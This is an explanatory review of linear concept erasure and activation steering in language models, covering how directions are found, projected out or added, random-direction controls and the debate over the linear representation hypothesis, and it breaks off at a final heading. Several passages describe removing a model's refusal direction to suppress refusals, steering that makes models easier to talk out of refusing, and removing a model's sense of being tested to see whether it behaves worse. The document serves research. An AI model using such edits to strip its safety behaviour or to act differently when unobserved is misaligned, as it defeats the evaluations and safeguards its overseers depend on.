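# Limits of linear concept erasure and activation steering in large language models

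## How a direction in a model's activations is found, removed and added

Linear concept erasure and activation steering both edit a large language model while it runs, without retraining it. The model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and many concepts, such as the sentiment of a review or the harmfulness of a request, correspond at least roughly to directions in the space of those numbers. Linear concept erasure removes a direction so that simple classifiers can no longer detect the concept. Activation steering adds a direction to shift the model's behaviour, for instance towards gloomier text or refusing requests.

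Both techniques come from interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list directions of this kind among the things most interpretability tools now rely on. Steering is appealing partly because it usually needs less data than further training, leaves the model's parameters unchanged and takes little compute to apply, as Braun (2025) notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Safety researchers can also remove a model's internal representation of being in a test and see whether it then behaves worse. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports such an experiment on Anthropic's Claude models. How much researchers can learn from it depends on how precisely the edit removes that representation, and they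 disagree about how precise such edits are.

### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. A vector is a list of numbers, typically thousands of them. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention brings information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector. The feed-forward block, a small neural network, then processes each token's vector separately.

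Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes a new vector of the same length and adds it to what was there. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the two steps in essentially this form, with x for the vector of one token as it enters a layer:

a = x + attention(x and the vectors of all earlier tokens)

x_next = a + feed-forward(a)

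The residual stream is the running total at each token position. This view of transformers goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). At layer 20, the total is the starting vector plus everything the attention and feed-forward parts of the lower layers have added. After the last layer, the model multiplies the total by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Here, an activation is the list of numbers the model holds for one token at one layer.

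Although the residual stream is a sum, subtracting a concept's vector is not guaranteed to remove the concept, and adding more of the vector is not guaranteed to strengthen it. The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains why. Suppose someone adds a vector v at layer 10. Layer 11 then receives a different input and computes a different contribution, as does every layer above it. The feed-forward blocks and the normalisation step that rescales vectors between layers are nonlinear, and attention also draws on other tokens. The stream at layer 20 is therefore neither the old total plus v nor the old total plus some simple function of v. Experiments show that additive edits often have sensible effects, but each edit has to be tested separately.

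### Three ways to find a direction

An activation with d numbers can be treated as a point in a space of d dimensions. A direction is a vector of length one in that space, and the hard part is choosing which one to use. The dot product of an activation with the direction, found by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results, measures how far the activation extends in that direction.

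The most common choice is the difference-in-means vector. To find a direction for refusal, Arditi and colleagues recorded a model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at a given layer and token position, averaged each set and subtracted one average from the other. The resulting vector's direction shows how the two averages differ, and its length is the distance between them. They repeated this at every layer and at each of the few formatting tokens that follow the instruction, which produced many candidates. Using a separate set of 32 examples of each kind, they chose the vector that best suppressed refusal when removed and best induced it when added, with little other change to the model. The direction a paper presents for a concept is thus often one selected from many candidates. Selection methods vary too, according to *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation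 Steering in Language Models* (2026), with some researchers picking by hand the vector with the strongest or most interpretable effect and others relying on a statistic such as the similarity between candidates.

Contrastive activation addition, a popular variant, takes matched pairs, such as one question with two opposite answers, and averages the differences in activations across the pairs. Because each side has the same number of examples, this average equals the difference between the two sides' mean activations.

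Training a linear probe is another way to find a direction. The researcher trains a classifier that computes w·h + b from an activation h and predicts that the concept is present when the result is positive. The weight vector w, scaled to length one, is the direction. It can be far from the difference in means, because the probe is trained to tell the two sets apart, and a large average gap helps little if the numbers also vary a lot. For example, suppose each activation has only two numbers, which vary independently. When the concept is present, the first number is higher by 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and the second is higher by 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference in means is (2, 1), mostly along the first number. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard way of fitting a linear classifier, divides each gap by the variance and gets (2/16, 1/0.25), or (0.125,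 4), which is almost entirely along the second. The two directions are about 60 degrees apart, and either could reasonably be called "the direction of the concept". Braun accordingly treats the difference-in-means line, the direction of a logistic-regression probe and the discriminant direction as separate objects.

The remaining method optimizes a vector directly for its effect on the model's output, without averaging activations. The researcher freezes the model, adds an arbitrary vector v at some layer and measures how probable the model makes a chosen target text. Gradient descent then adjusts v to make that text more or less probable. A single example can be enough. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* recommends the method for cases such as deceptive models, where a tester lacks the large contrasting datasets that averaging requires. Hewitt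 (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adds a penalty for changing the model's output probabilities more than necessary, and argues that vectors found by gradient descent steer better than differences in means while keeping the text fluent. The resulting v may be a vector that the model never produces in ordinary use.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also finds directions from a model's outputs. For every token in the vocabulary, it estimates how a small change in an activation alters the model's tendency to produce that token, now or later in the text, and averages the estimate over a thousand prompts. This gives one vector per token at each layer and requires no labelled examples.

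### The two edits

Projecting out removes whatever part of an activation lies along a direction. For an activation h and a direction r of length one, the edit is

h' = h − (h·r)r

Steering adds a multiple of a vector v, where the multiplier α is the steering strength:

h' = h + αv

A two-dimensional example shows how a direction is removed and added. Let the activation be h = (3, 1) and the direction be r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. Their dot product is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Projecting out r subtracts 2.6r = (1.56, 2.08) from h and leaves (1.44, −1.08), whose dot product with r is zero. Steering with v = r and α = 2 adds (1.2, 1.6) to the original h and gives (4.2, 2.6), whose dot product with r is 4.6, or 2 more than before.

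Projecting out r subtracts an amount that depends on the activation. A second activation, (−1, 2), has a dot product of 1 with r, so projection subtracts 1r from it, compared with 2.6r from the first. Steering instead adds the same vector to every activation, which *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) describes as a fixed global perturbation. A negative α therefore suppresses a concept but doesn't generally remove it. For example, subtracting 2.6r from every activation brings the first activation's dot product with r to 0, but the second's to −1.6.

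Steering strengths are also hard to compare between papers, because the same multiplier can produce edits of different sizes depending on how the direction is scaled. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) scales its refusal direction to length one and sets the strength with α. Arditi and colleagues add the raw difference-in-means vector with no multiplier, which shifts the average harmless activation onto the average harmful one.

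Projecting out a direction sets the activation's component along it to zero, which may not be a neutral value. For example, if activations average 1.5 along r without the concept and 4 with it, setting the component to zero moves both kinds to a value that neither normally takes. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) warns that an activation edited this way may not represent anything meaningful, and reports that one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced nonsense after the edit. That model is recurrent, not a transformer, so the result is better evidence that the problem can occur than that it is common.

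Setting the component along one direction to zero is also not enough for linear erasure, which means that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess. In the two-number example above, projecting out the probe's direction leaves nearly all of the gap of 2 in the first number, and a newly trained probe could find it. Some methods offer a stronger guarantee, and LEACE is the best known of them.

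### Which layers and which tokens

Each formula applies to a single activation, but a model produces many thousands of activations when it processes a page of text. Arditi and colleagues add their vector at every token position, but only at one layer. They project the direction out at every position in every layer, twice per layer, after attention and after the feed-forward block.

Each layer adds its output to a running total, so a vector added at layer 10 stays in the sum unless a later part of the model cancels it. A component removed at layer 10 can return at layer 11, because that layer may compute the concept again from other information in the stream, or attention may copy it from a token that nobody edited. Projecting out the direction at one layer therefore tests whether the component present at that point mattered for the behaviour. Doing so at every layer is a much larger intervention,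 and tests whether the model can work without the direction. Readers need to know which of these the researchers did to interpret a report that "removing the direction had no effect".

Token positions matter for a similar reason. Attention runs forwards only, so an edit at the fifth token can influence later tokens but never the first four. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) add their vector only at positions after the prompt, which leaves the model's processing of the question unchanged. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) found that the choice of position can determine the result in work on sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations. Researchers commonly delete one such direction at a single token position and record the effect on the output. This measurement cannot distinguish a stable effect of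 the direction from a peculiarity of that token.

### Effective is not the same as selective

An edit is effective if it changes the intended behaviour and selective if it leaves other behaviours unchanged. An edit can be effective without being selective, even in two dimensions. Let a second concept have the direction s = (1, 0), so that the first number of an activation is its reading. For h = (3, 1) that reading is 3. Adding 2r raises it to 4.2, and projecting out r cuts it to 1.44. Both edits use only r, but they change the second concept's reading because r and s are not at right angles. Their dot product is 0.6, so moving an activation along r also moves it 0.6 times as far along s. A space of a few thousand dimensions has room for only a few thousand directions at exact right angles, and a language model presumably distinguishes many more concepts than that. Later layers can then spread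 a disturbance further, in ways that the angle at the edited layer does not predict.

Steering a language model on one behaviour can also change others. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering a model on behaviours other than refusal made it easier or harder to talk out of its refusals, and attributes this to overlap between the steering vectors and the part of activation space involved in refusal. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé observe that researchers have widely studied whether steering produces the intended behaviour, but have studied much less whether it leaves other behaviours unchanged. They say this gap is greatest for behaviours close to the target, where one would expect side effects.

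Braun reviews evidence that a steering vector with a good average effect can have no effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others, and that high steering strengths degrade the text. This degradation can make steering look more effective than it is, because incoherent text no longer shows the behaviour under test and a crude score will count that as a success.

### The random-direction control

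Adding any sufficiently large vector to the residual stream will change a model's behaviour. To attribute the change to a concept, researchers have to rule out that a meaningless vector of the same length would have worked as well. They usually do this by drawing random directions, scaling them to match the steering vector, applying them in the same places and comparing the effects. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five random vectors of the same length as the steering vector and subtracts their effect from the measured one. In the main condition, the standardised effect varied only from 4.84 to 5.06 depending on which random vector served as the control.

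The comparison requires changes of equal size, and researchers can easily get this wrong. When *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* deleted dictionary directions, the typical deletion had a length of 3.60 for the most rarely active directions and 14.76 for the most frequently active. The paper then compared the rarest directions' effect on the output with that of a control, matching directions from a randomised dictionary. The rarest directions had 0.68 times the control's raw effect but 1.69 times its effect per unit of length.

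Vectors of equal length may still disturb a model by different amounts, since its output is more sensitive along some directions than others. Luo and colleagues therefore scaled each vector until it shifted the model's output probabilities on unrelated prompts by the same small amount. They then measured how the vectors affected resistance to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user at the expense of truth, in the open model Qwen3-14B. Their difference-in-means vector raised the score gap between the two possible answers by 4.23 on average. None of 320 random directions raised it as much, and 95 per cent of them stayed below 2.35.

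Beating random directions is weak evidence for the vector, although it is the usual standard, because nearly all directions in a space this large are almost at right angles to any given vector. The cosine between two directions is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles, and in this experiment it varied around zero with a standard deviation of only 0.014. The comparison therefore showed only that the vector beats directions almost unrelated to it. Luo and colleagues also built a harder control from the same matched pairs by randomly reversing the sign of each pair's difference before averaging. This is meant to scramble the concept while keeping everything else about the construction the same. Four of the 320 scrambled vectors beat the real one, which was enough for the real vector to fail the test that the team had fixed in advance.

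This failure should be interpreted cautiously because the scrambling was far from complete. A quarter of the scrambled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector, and the four that outperformed it were all above 0.80. Each pair's difference points partly along the overall average, so a random mixture of differences keeps some component in that direction, positive or negative, and scaling the mixture back up to full strength restores that component. Using more pairs does not fix this, since the component and the rest of the mixture shrink together. Among the scrambled vectors, the effect rose almost in step with the cosine (a rank correlation of 0.94). Most likely, a broad range of neighbouring directions produces the behaviour, and the effect fades gradually as the direction turns away from the vector found by averaging. A random-direction control can show that an effect is more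 than general disturbance, but it cannot identify one direction in that range as the concept's own.

### Three views of what such edits achieve

According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts are directions in activation space. On this view, an edit along the right direction acts on the concept itself, and poor results suggest a badly estimated direction. Hewitt argues instead that a network may respond to the same direction in quite different ways, so nobody should rely on directions having fixed meanings. Others set aside what concepts are and judge steering by how it performs across many models and against alternatives such as prompting. In *Steering off Course*, for example, Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families (the original studies had used a handful) and found that the results varied substantially.

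The disagreement is about questions that experiments can address. How much of the information about a concept lies along one direction at one layer, and what can a probe still recover after erasure? Do later layers restore what an edit removed? Is the direction that best predicts a concept the one the model uses in its computation? When steering changes the intended behaviour, how much else changes with it?

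## The view that concepts are directions that can be edited

The simplest reason to expect erasure and steering to work is the linear representation hypothesis, an idea that predates the transformer. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that a small language model's word vectors followed a rough arithmetic. "King" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", so one fixed vector could turn a male word into its female counterpart. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) credits the hypothesis's current wording to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic. Two papers used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022, and 447 did in 2025.

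### Concepts add, and intensity is length

The hypothesis comes with two working claims, which Hewitt quotes from a July 2024 note by Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic. One is that concepts combine by addition: when a text is both informal and about Monday, its activation contains the vector for informality plus the vector for Monday. The other is that intensity is length, so an ambiguous reference to Monday contributes a shorter Monday vector than an explicit one. Together they give a formula for any activation h:

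h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Each w is a unit vector in a concept's direction, and each f is how strongly that concept is present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the f values to sliders that the model sets as it processes a text. Steering with αw₁ changes f₁ to f₁ + α and leaves the other f values unchanged.

The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis is that all the concepts a network uses are directions, and the weak form is that some are. Editing one concept requires only that the weak form hold for that concept. A successful probe is not enough to establish this, because a researcher may be able to read a concept from a direction that the model does not use. Lee and colleagues describe how Park and colleagues (2024) separated three claims about concepts that come in opposed pairs, such as king and queen. The claims are that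 the differences between the words in each pair share a common subspace, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it. Park and colleagues showed that these claims fit together under a suitable way of measuring angles. However, their proof covers only the last layer, and most steering happens in the middle of the network, where support for the view has to come from experiments.

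### Storing more concepts than there are dimensions

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly instead of keeping them at exact right angles.

High-dimensional spaces have room for many nearly perpendicular directions. Two random directions in d dimensions have a cosine of typical size 1/√d, which accounts for the 0.014 that Luo and colleagues found in Qwen3-14B, where d is 5,120. The chance that the cosine exceeds 0.1 in size is below 2e^(−d × 0.1²/2), or about 1.5 in 100 billion. A set of 100,000 random directions contains about 5 billion pairs, so the chance that no pair overlaps by more than 0.1 is above 90 per cent. Allowing that small overlap makes room for about twenty times as many directions as requiring exact right angles.

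Superposition causes interference between concepts. Measuring an activation along w₁ gives f₁ plus a small contribution from every other concept present, equal to that concept's strength times its overlap with w₁. If 50 other concepts are present at strength 1, their contributions partly cancel, and the typical error is √50 × 0.014, or about 0.1. A concept present at strength 1 still stands out clearly. If all 100,000 were present at once, the error would be about 4.4, too large for the concept to be detected. Superposition therefore works only if concepts are sparse, meaning that any one passage involves few of them, which seems true of language. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts that sparse features did come to share dimensions in this way in the simplified networks that Elhage and colleagues trained.

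The same theory shows that a network can store concepts linearly but read them nonlinearly. Suppose two concepts point in opposite directions along a single dimension, so that h = f₁ − f₂, where the strengths f₁ and f₂ are never negative and the concepts rarely occur together. A network can then recover f₁ by replacing negative values of h with zero, and f₂ by doing the same to −h. This recovery becomes nearly perfect as the concepts get rarer, while any linear readout misses at least half of each concept's variance. Shi and colleagues report a similar gap on a larger scale. To recover every combination of the concepts present, a single linear map needs a width that grows almost with the square of their number, whereas suitable nonlinear methods need a width roughly proportional to their number. So even if the formula for h is exactly right, later layers need not respond in proportion to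 a change in f₁.

### From activation addition to persona vectors

An early success for the view came from a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Nanda and colleagues (2023) used linear probes to try to recover the state of the board from the model's activations. Probes for black and white pieces were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate, but probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99 per cent at the fourth of seven layers. Supporters of the linear view infer that a failed probe may mean the researcher tested for the wrong concept. That is reasonable, but it also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, as Lee and colleagues complain of its weak form.

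In 2023, Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, which uses directions in a model's activations to control its output. They ran a model on two contrasting prompts, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the difference while the model generated other text. This shifted sentiment from negative to positive and made text less toxic. In 2024, Rimsky and colleagues applied a contrastive variant to Llama 2 chat models, averaging the differences across prompt pairs to cancel features specific to any one pair. The same year, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it made the model mention the bridge in its answers. Arditi and colleagues extended the idea to safety training by finding that refusal also follows a direction.

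*Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) shows how much can depend on the way a concept's direction is estimated. The method averages a model's activations on texts of one kind, then subtracts the average over texts in general. After the subtraction, the vector for fantasy stories pointed towards words such as "enchanted" and "magical", and the one for sports towards "victorious" and "cheering". Without it, the vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports all pointed towards the same words, including "enormous" and "massive". Someone who steered with these uncorrected vectors might have concluded that genres have no directions, although the problem was in the averaging.

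Anthropic's persona vectors method, published in 2025, automated the extraction of directions for character traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to invent facts. Given a description of a trait, a language model writes instructions that call for the trait and others that call for its opposite. The trait's vector is the difference between the mean activations under the two sets of instructions, and researchers can use it to steer a model or to watch for the trait during training. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* applies a similar subtraction to weights. It trains one copy of a model towards a trait and another away from it, then subtracts one weight change from the other. Steering with that difference often generalised further than activation steering, which suggests that the contrast between opposites is useful beyond the residual stream.

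### One vector per layer in place of reinforcement learning

All these vectors target something a person could name in advance. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, tested whether vectors could also reproduce the effect of a whole training run. For each task, they trained a "teacher" model with ordinary reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, in areas such as mathematics, science and coding. They then froze the original model, added one vector at each of a set of layers, and trained only those vectors to make the frozen model imitate the teacher. Each vector was the same for every input and every token. On most tasks, the vectors recovered over 85 per cent of the teacher's gain.

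This is probably the most impressive result for the linear view, since a few thousand numbers per layer reproduced most of the effect of changes spread over billions of parameters. It doesn't extend to training in general. When the teacher was not trained with reinforcement learning, the vectors transferred far less of its ability, and some runs collapsed. A natural reading is that reinforcement learning mostly makes the model use abilities it already has, which adding a constant vector can also do.

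The choice of layer also mattered. A vector at a single lower or middle layer worked well, but one near the output did much worse, and longer training barely helped. Cai and colleagues then kept one direction per layer but let its strength vary from token to token. Performance improved at all four late layers they tried, while a control with the same number of parameters and a constant strength showed no such improvement. They suggest that the many nonlinear layers after an early vector can turn a constant addition into a different effect in each context, while a late vector has few layers after it. If so, early vectors succeed partly because of nonlinear processing that the formula for h leaves out.

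The study also gives reason to doubt that a behaviour has a single direction. Cai and colleagues trained successive sets of vectors, each at right angles to all earlier sets at every layer. On a science benchmark, the first set brought a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 67.5 per cent accuracy, and the eighth still brought it to 62.0 per cent. The directions were not arbitrary, however. Different training set-ups for the same task produced similar directions, and across pairs of scientific subjects, training on one subject helped more with the other when their directions were more similar (R² = 0.91, though from only six pairs).

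These directions were also not the ones along which activations vary most. Cai and colleagues found that only 1 to 2 per cent of the vectors' squared length lay in the most variable 10 per cent of dimensions, compared with 10 per cent for a random vector. Confining the vectors to the most variable 30 per cent of dimensions did not meaningfully improve accuracy. A direction can therefore have a considerable effect on behaviour while accounting for very little of the variation in activations.

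### A direction for "I'm just an AI"

A more ordinary target is the disclaimers that chatbots attach to answers about themselves. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) first showed that the chat template, the formatting that marks whose turn it is, strongly affects these disclaimers. Across eight open models, disclaimers appeared in 53 per cent of answers to questions about the model itself when the template was used and 36 per cent when it was not. Claims of experience, such as "I feel", rose from 1 per cent with the template to 15 per cent without it.

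For three of the models, Maczan computed a difference-in-means vector between disclaiming and other text at the middle layer, then added or subtracted twice that vector at every generated token.

| Model (with template) | Disclaimer rate, unsteered | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 70% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 75% | 90% | 65% |

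On average, adding the vector raised the disclaimer rate by 21 points and subtracting it lowered the rate by 15.6. Without the template, adding the vector brought all three models to or above the rate the template produces. A random vector of equal length had no meaningful effect in Llama and Gemma. In Qwen it lowered the rate by 25 points, more than the 10 points from subtracting the real vector, and Maczan has no confirmed explanation for this. So for Qwen, only the increase is good evidence that the direction is related to disclaimers.

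The effect grew with the vector's length over a narrow range. At a strength of 1 the vector did almost nothing. At 3, subtracting it nearly eliminated disclaimers, but adding it worked less well than at 2, and 15 per cent of the outputs were broken. At 6 all the outputs were broken. Maczan also found a separate direction for claims of experience, whose cosine with the disclaimer direction ranged from 0.17 to 0.44. Reducing disclaimers mostly left those claims unchanged, so the two are not opposite ends of a single scale. This is some evidence of selectivity, although claims of experience are so rare under the template that they could hardly have fallen.

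### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small model

In November 2026, an edit to a model's weights turned out to contain a steering direction. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make the small open model Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without training it. Astra changed 0.016 per cent of the model's weights, and its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. The edit fixed a fault in the model's "thinking" mode, in which it tends to repeat itself until it runs out of tokens. Novaknown points out in *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) that with this mode off, which is the default, the unedited model already scores 44 to 52 per cent.

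Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, worked through the mathematics. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, one productive and one repetitive in each pair, and computed their difference-in-means vector. Scaled to length one, this is the loop direction u. A feed-forward block's last step is to multiply its internal numbers m by a matrix W. Astra's edit in effect replaces W with W + uvᵀ, where v holds one number for each column of W. The block then adds to the residual stream

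Wm + (v·m)u

which is what it would have added anyway, plus a push along u whose strength depends on the token. One choice of v exactly cancels whatever the block would have written along u, so the edit projects u out of the block's output. Doing this in two layers raised accuracy on training problems from about 9 to 33 per cent. Tripling the change, so that the blocks pushed away from looping, gave 48 per cent. A random direction gave 12.5 per cent.

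In *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (posted as ZhiW, 2026), Zhi Wang and three colleagues at UC San Diego also concluded that the edit is equivalent to steering along a fixed direction with a strength that depends on context. When they kept the direction and trained the part that sets the strength, the edit could work even better. This fits Cai and colleagues' result near the output, where a fixed direction also did better with a variable strength.

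However, a constant strength can be enough. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, trained a small fraction of the same model's weights on its own correct answers, which raised its score within 4,096 tokens from 15.4 per cent to between 39.0 and 45.5 per cent. The training concentrated on one channel in each of the first three layers. These channels hardly vary, so the training amounted to adding a constant. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model matched the accuracy of an edit confined to those channels. The Astra case is good evidence that a direction can control a fault like looping. It is weaker evidence about abilities, because on Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the score only from 6.8 to at most 7.7 per cent.

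### What the view predicts

Taken literally, the formula for h predicts that steering has small side effects on unrelated concepts. Adding αw₁ should typically change the reading of an unrelated concept by only about 0.014α in a model the size of Qwen3-14B. The readings of related concepts should change more, in proportion to the overlap between their directions and w₁.

Adding two edit vectors should also produce both effects and no third one. Syed's results loosely support this. Astra's edit alone scored 52.1 per cent on MATH-500, a half-strength version of Syed's edit scored 46.7, and the two together scored 62.2. Both edits target the same looping fault, though, so a stricter test would combine vectors for unrelated behaviours. Hewitt has built pairs of vectors whose sum steers towards a task unrelated to either vector's effect.

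Finally, the effect should be stable across inputs, because the edit raises f₁ by the same α whatever the text is about. A behaviour already at its maximum cannot rise further, but the same vector should not increase the behaviour on some inputs and decrease it on others. Steering sometimes does this. Defenders of the view can blame a badly estimated direction, but they then need to find a better estimate that removes the reversals.

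## The view that networks do not compute with fixed directions

The structural objection to the linear view is that a concept may have no fixed direction, in which case there is no better estimate to find. A network is a stack of nonlinear functions, and training rewards it only for producing the right text. Nothing in training requires a vector to have the same effect regardless of its length, the context or the other vectors it is combined with.

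Hewitt's earlier note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, argues that transformers are not specially suited to adding and subtracting concepts as fixed directions just because the residual stream is a sum. The activations of a network with no residual stream are also a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 on the latest layer and 0 on the rest. Steering still often works, and the note tentatively suggests that the residual design makes it easier for training to find functions that use information additively. If so, additive behaviour is a tendency that training produces, and it may hold for one concept but not another.

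### One vector for four behaviours

In November 2026, Hewitt tried to build counterexamples to the linear hypothesis using ordinary language models and common steering goals. The first experiment was a search for a single vector v and four strengths, one for each of four tasks. Adding α₁v should make the model perform only the first task, adding α₂v only the second, and so on.

In one task, the model must write with negative sentiment, and another language model judges the result. One sample request is for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop. Hewitt had used positive sentiment in earlier work but dropped it because the examples tend to be positive anyway. Hewitt finds the vector by gradient descent and bases the penalty for unnecessary changes to the output on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

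The search found one vector that, at four different lengths, steered the model to do four different tasks. This contradicts the claim that a vector's length represents the intensity of its concept. If a vector represents gloom, a longer copy should make the text gloomier, but changing the length of this vector made the model do a different task.

Simple arithmetic shows how a network could respond this way. The internal units of a feed-forward block compute something close to max(0, z), which stays at zero until z becomes positive and then rises. Let α be the steering strength and combine three such units:

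max(0, α − 1) − 2 max(0, α − 2) + max(0, α − 3)

The result is zero up to α = 1, rises to 1 at α = 2, falls back to zero at α = 3 and stays there. If this combination drives a behaviour, the behaviour appears only at strengths near 2. Another three units with different thresholds can produce a second behaviour over a different range, so four behaviours need only twelve of the thousands of units in a feed-forward block. Hewitt's vector may work differently, but the example shows that a few units are enough to produce the pattern.

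### Two vectors with an unrelated sum

Hewitt's second experiment tests the claim that concepts combine by addition. Hewitt finds a vector v₁ that steers for one task and a vector v₂ that steers for another, such that v₁ + v₂ steers selectively for an unrelated third task. On the linear view, the sum should have produced both of the first two behaviours.

Three units are enough to imitate this result. Let x be the amount of v₁ in the activation and y the amount of v₂:

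- first behaviour: max(0, x − 2y)
- second behaviour: max(0, y − 2x)
- third behaviour: max(0, x + y − 1)

With v₁ alone (x = 1, y = 0), only the first behaviour is active, and with v₂ alone, only the second is. With both, the first two units are at 0 and the third is at 1.

Fixed concept directions can produce the same pattern. Suppose v₁ is a mixture, 3w₁ + 2w₃, and v₂ is 3w₂ + 2w₃, where each w is the direction of one concept. Their sum is 3w₁ + 3w₂ + 4w₃. If the model's output shows only the strongest concept present, v₁ produces the concept for w₁, v₂ produces the one for w₂, and the sum produces the one for w₃, even though the vectors add exactly as the linear view predicts. Competition between concepts could also explain the first experiment, if the behaviours start from different baselines and grow at different rates as the steering strength rises.

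This defence works only if the behaviours cannot occur together, but a gloomy text can have most other properties too. The defence also makes the linear view much less useful in practice, because someone who tested v₁ and v₂ separately would name them after the first and second behaviours, and would then be wrong about what happens when both are present.

Hewitt's experiments show that such vectors exist, but not how common they are, because the search was designed to find them. Evidence on more ordinary vectors comes from attempts to steer for several concepts at once. Van der Weij and colleagues (2024) had little success merging the vectors for several behaviours into one, although adding the separate vectors at different places in the model was more promising. Hewitt cites this work and a 2026 paper by Hong and colleagues as signs that the linear hypothesis fails, but notes that both also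 offer ways to improve the results. These failures are milder than Hewitt's, because a merged vector has too little effect rather than producing an unrelated behaviour. Interference between overlapping directions could explain them.

### Whether the vectors are natural

The main reply to Hewitt is that the vectors are artificial. Gradient descent can adjust thousands of numbers at once, and it may find vectors that trigger responses the network never shows in ordinary use. The same technique can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by changing it in a way that people can't see. Hewitt's vectors may likewise show only how a model reacts to activations it would never produce, not how it represents sentiment. A difference-in-means vector is at least computed from activations that the model did produce.

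Hewitt anticipated the reply and sees no reason to call difference-in-means vectors, or those from sparse autoencoders, more natural, especially as they steer less well. Averages are also unusual points in a space of thousands of dimensions, because activations rarely fall near them. For example, if each of 5,120 numbers varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, a typical activation is about 72 units from the average (the square root of 5,120), and hardly any activation is much closer. But the difference between two averages can still be a sensible shift from one kind of activation to another. Hewitt invites anyone who thinks the distinction matters to define naturalness precisely and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples, and accepts that such a definition may exist.

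The reply also weakens some of the evidence for the linear view. Cai and colleagues reproduced most of the gains from reinforcement learning with vectors trained by gradient descent. If trained vectors are not evidence of how a model works, that result no longer supports the linear view.

The supposedly natural methods also agree poorly with one another. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) considers the evidence for the linear hypothesis overwhelming, yet warns that a direction estimated from a limited set of contrasting examples may pick up other factors that occur alongside the concept. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, tested whether steering vectors for 950 concepts could be broken down into the sparse-autoencoder directions for the same concepts. With four steering methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT, the matching direction appeared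 among the top 20 at most 0.4 per cent of the time, not significantly better than chance. The autoencoders could be at fault as easily as the steering vectors, but the two methods cannot both be finding the one natural direction for each concept. Behaviour alone may not identify such a direction, since Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, report that perturbations at right angles to one another can steer almost equally well.

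The most promising basis for a definition is the model's own neurons, the units of its feed-forward blocks. Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, so Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe it as a steering vector whose strength depends on context. They found that these vectors steer open models about as well as trained methods do. In the first part of the work, they switched neurons off or moved their outputs to other layers. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, and it contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the same word, "John", when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel.

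This is the best evidence against Hewitt's conclusion, because the model uses these vectors and later layers seem to respond to them fairly consistently. A definition could then count a vector as natural if one neuron, or a handful, adds it at strengths that occur in ordinary text. It would need the limit on neurons because some combination of thousands of them can produce almost any vector, and the limit on strength because researchers often steer at much higher strengths than occur in ordinary text. But most steering vectors in use would also have to meet this definition, and nobody has shown that a typical difference-in-means vector does.

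### Some concepts or all of them

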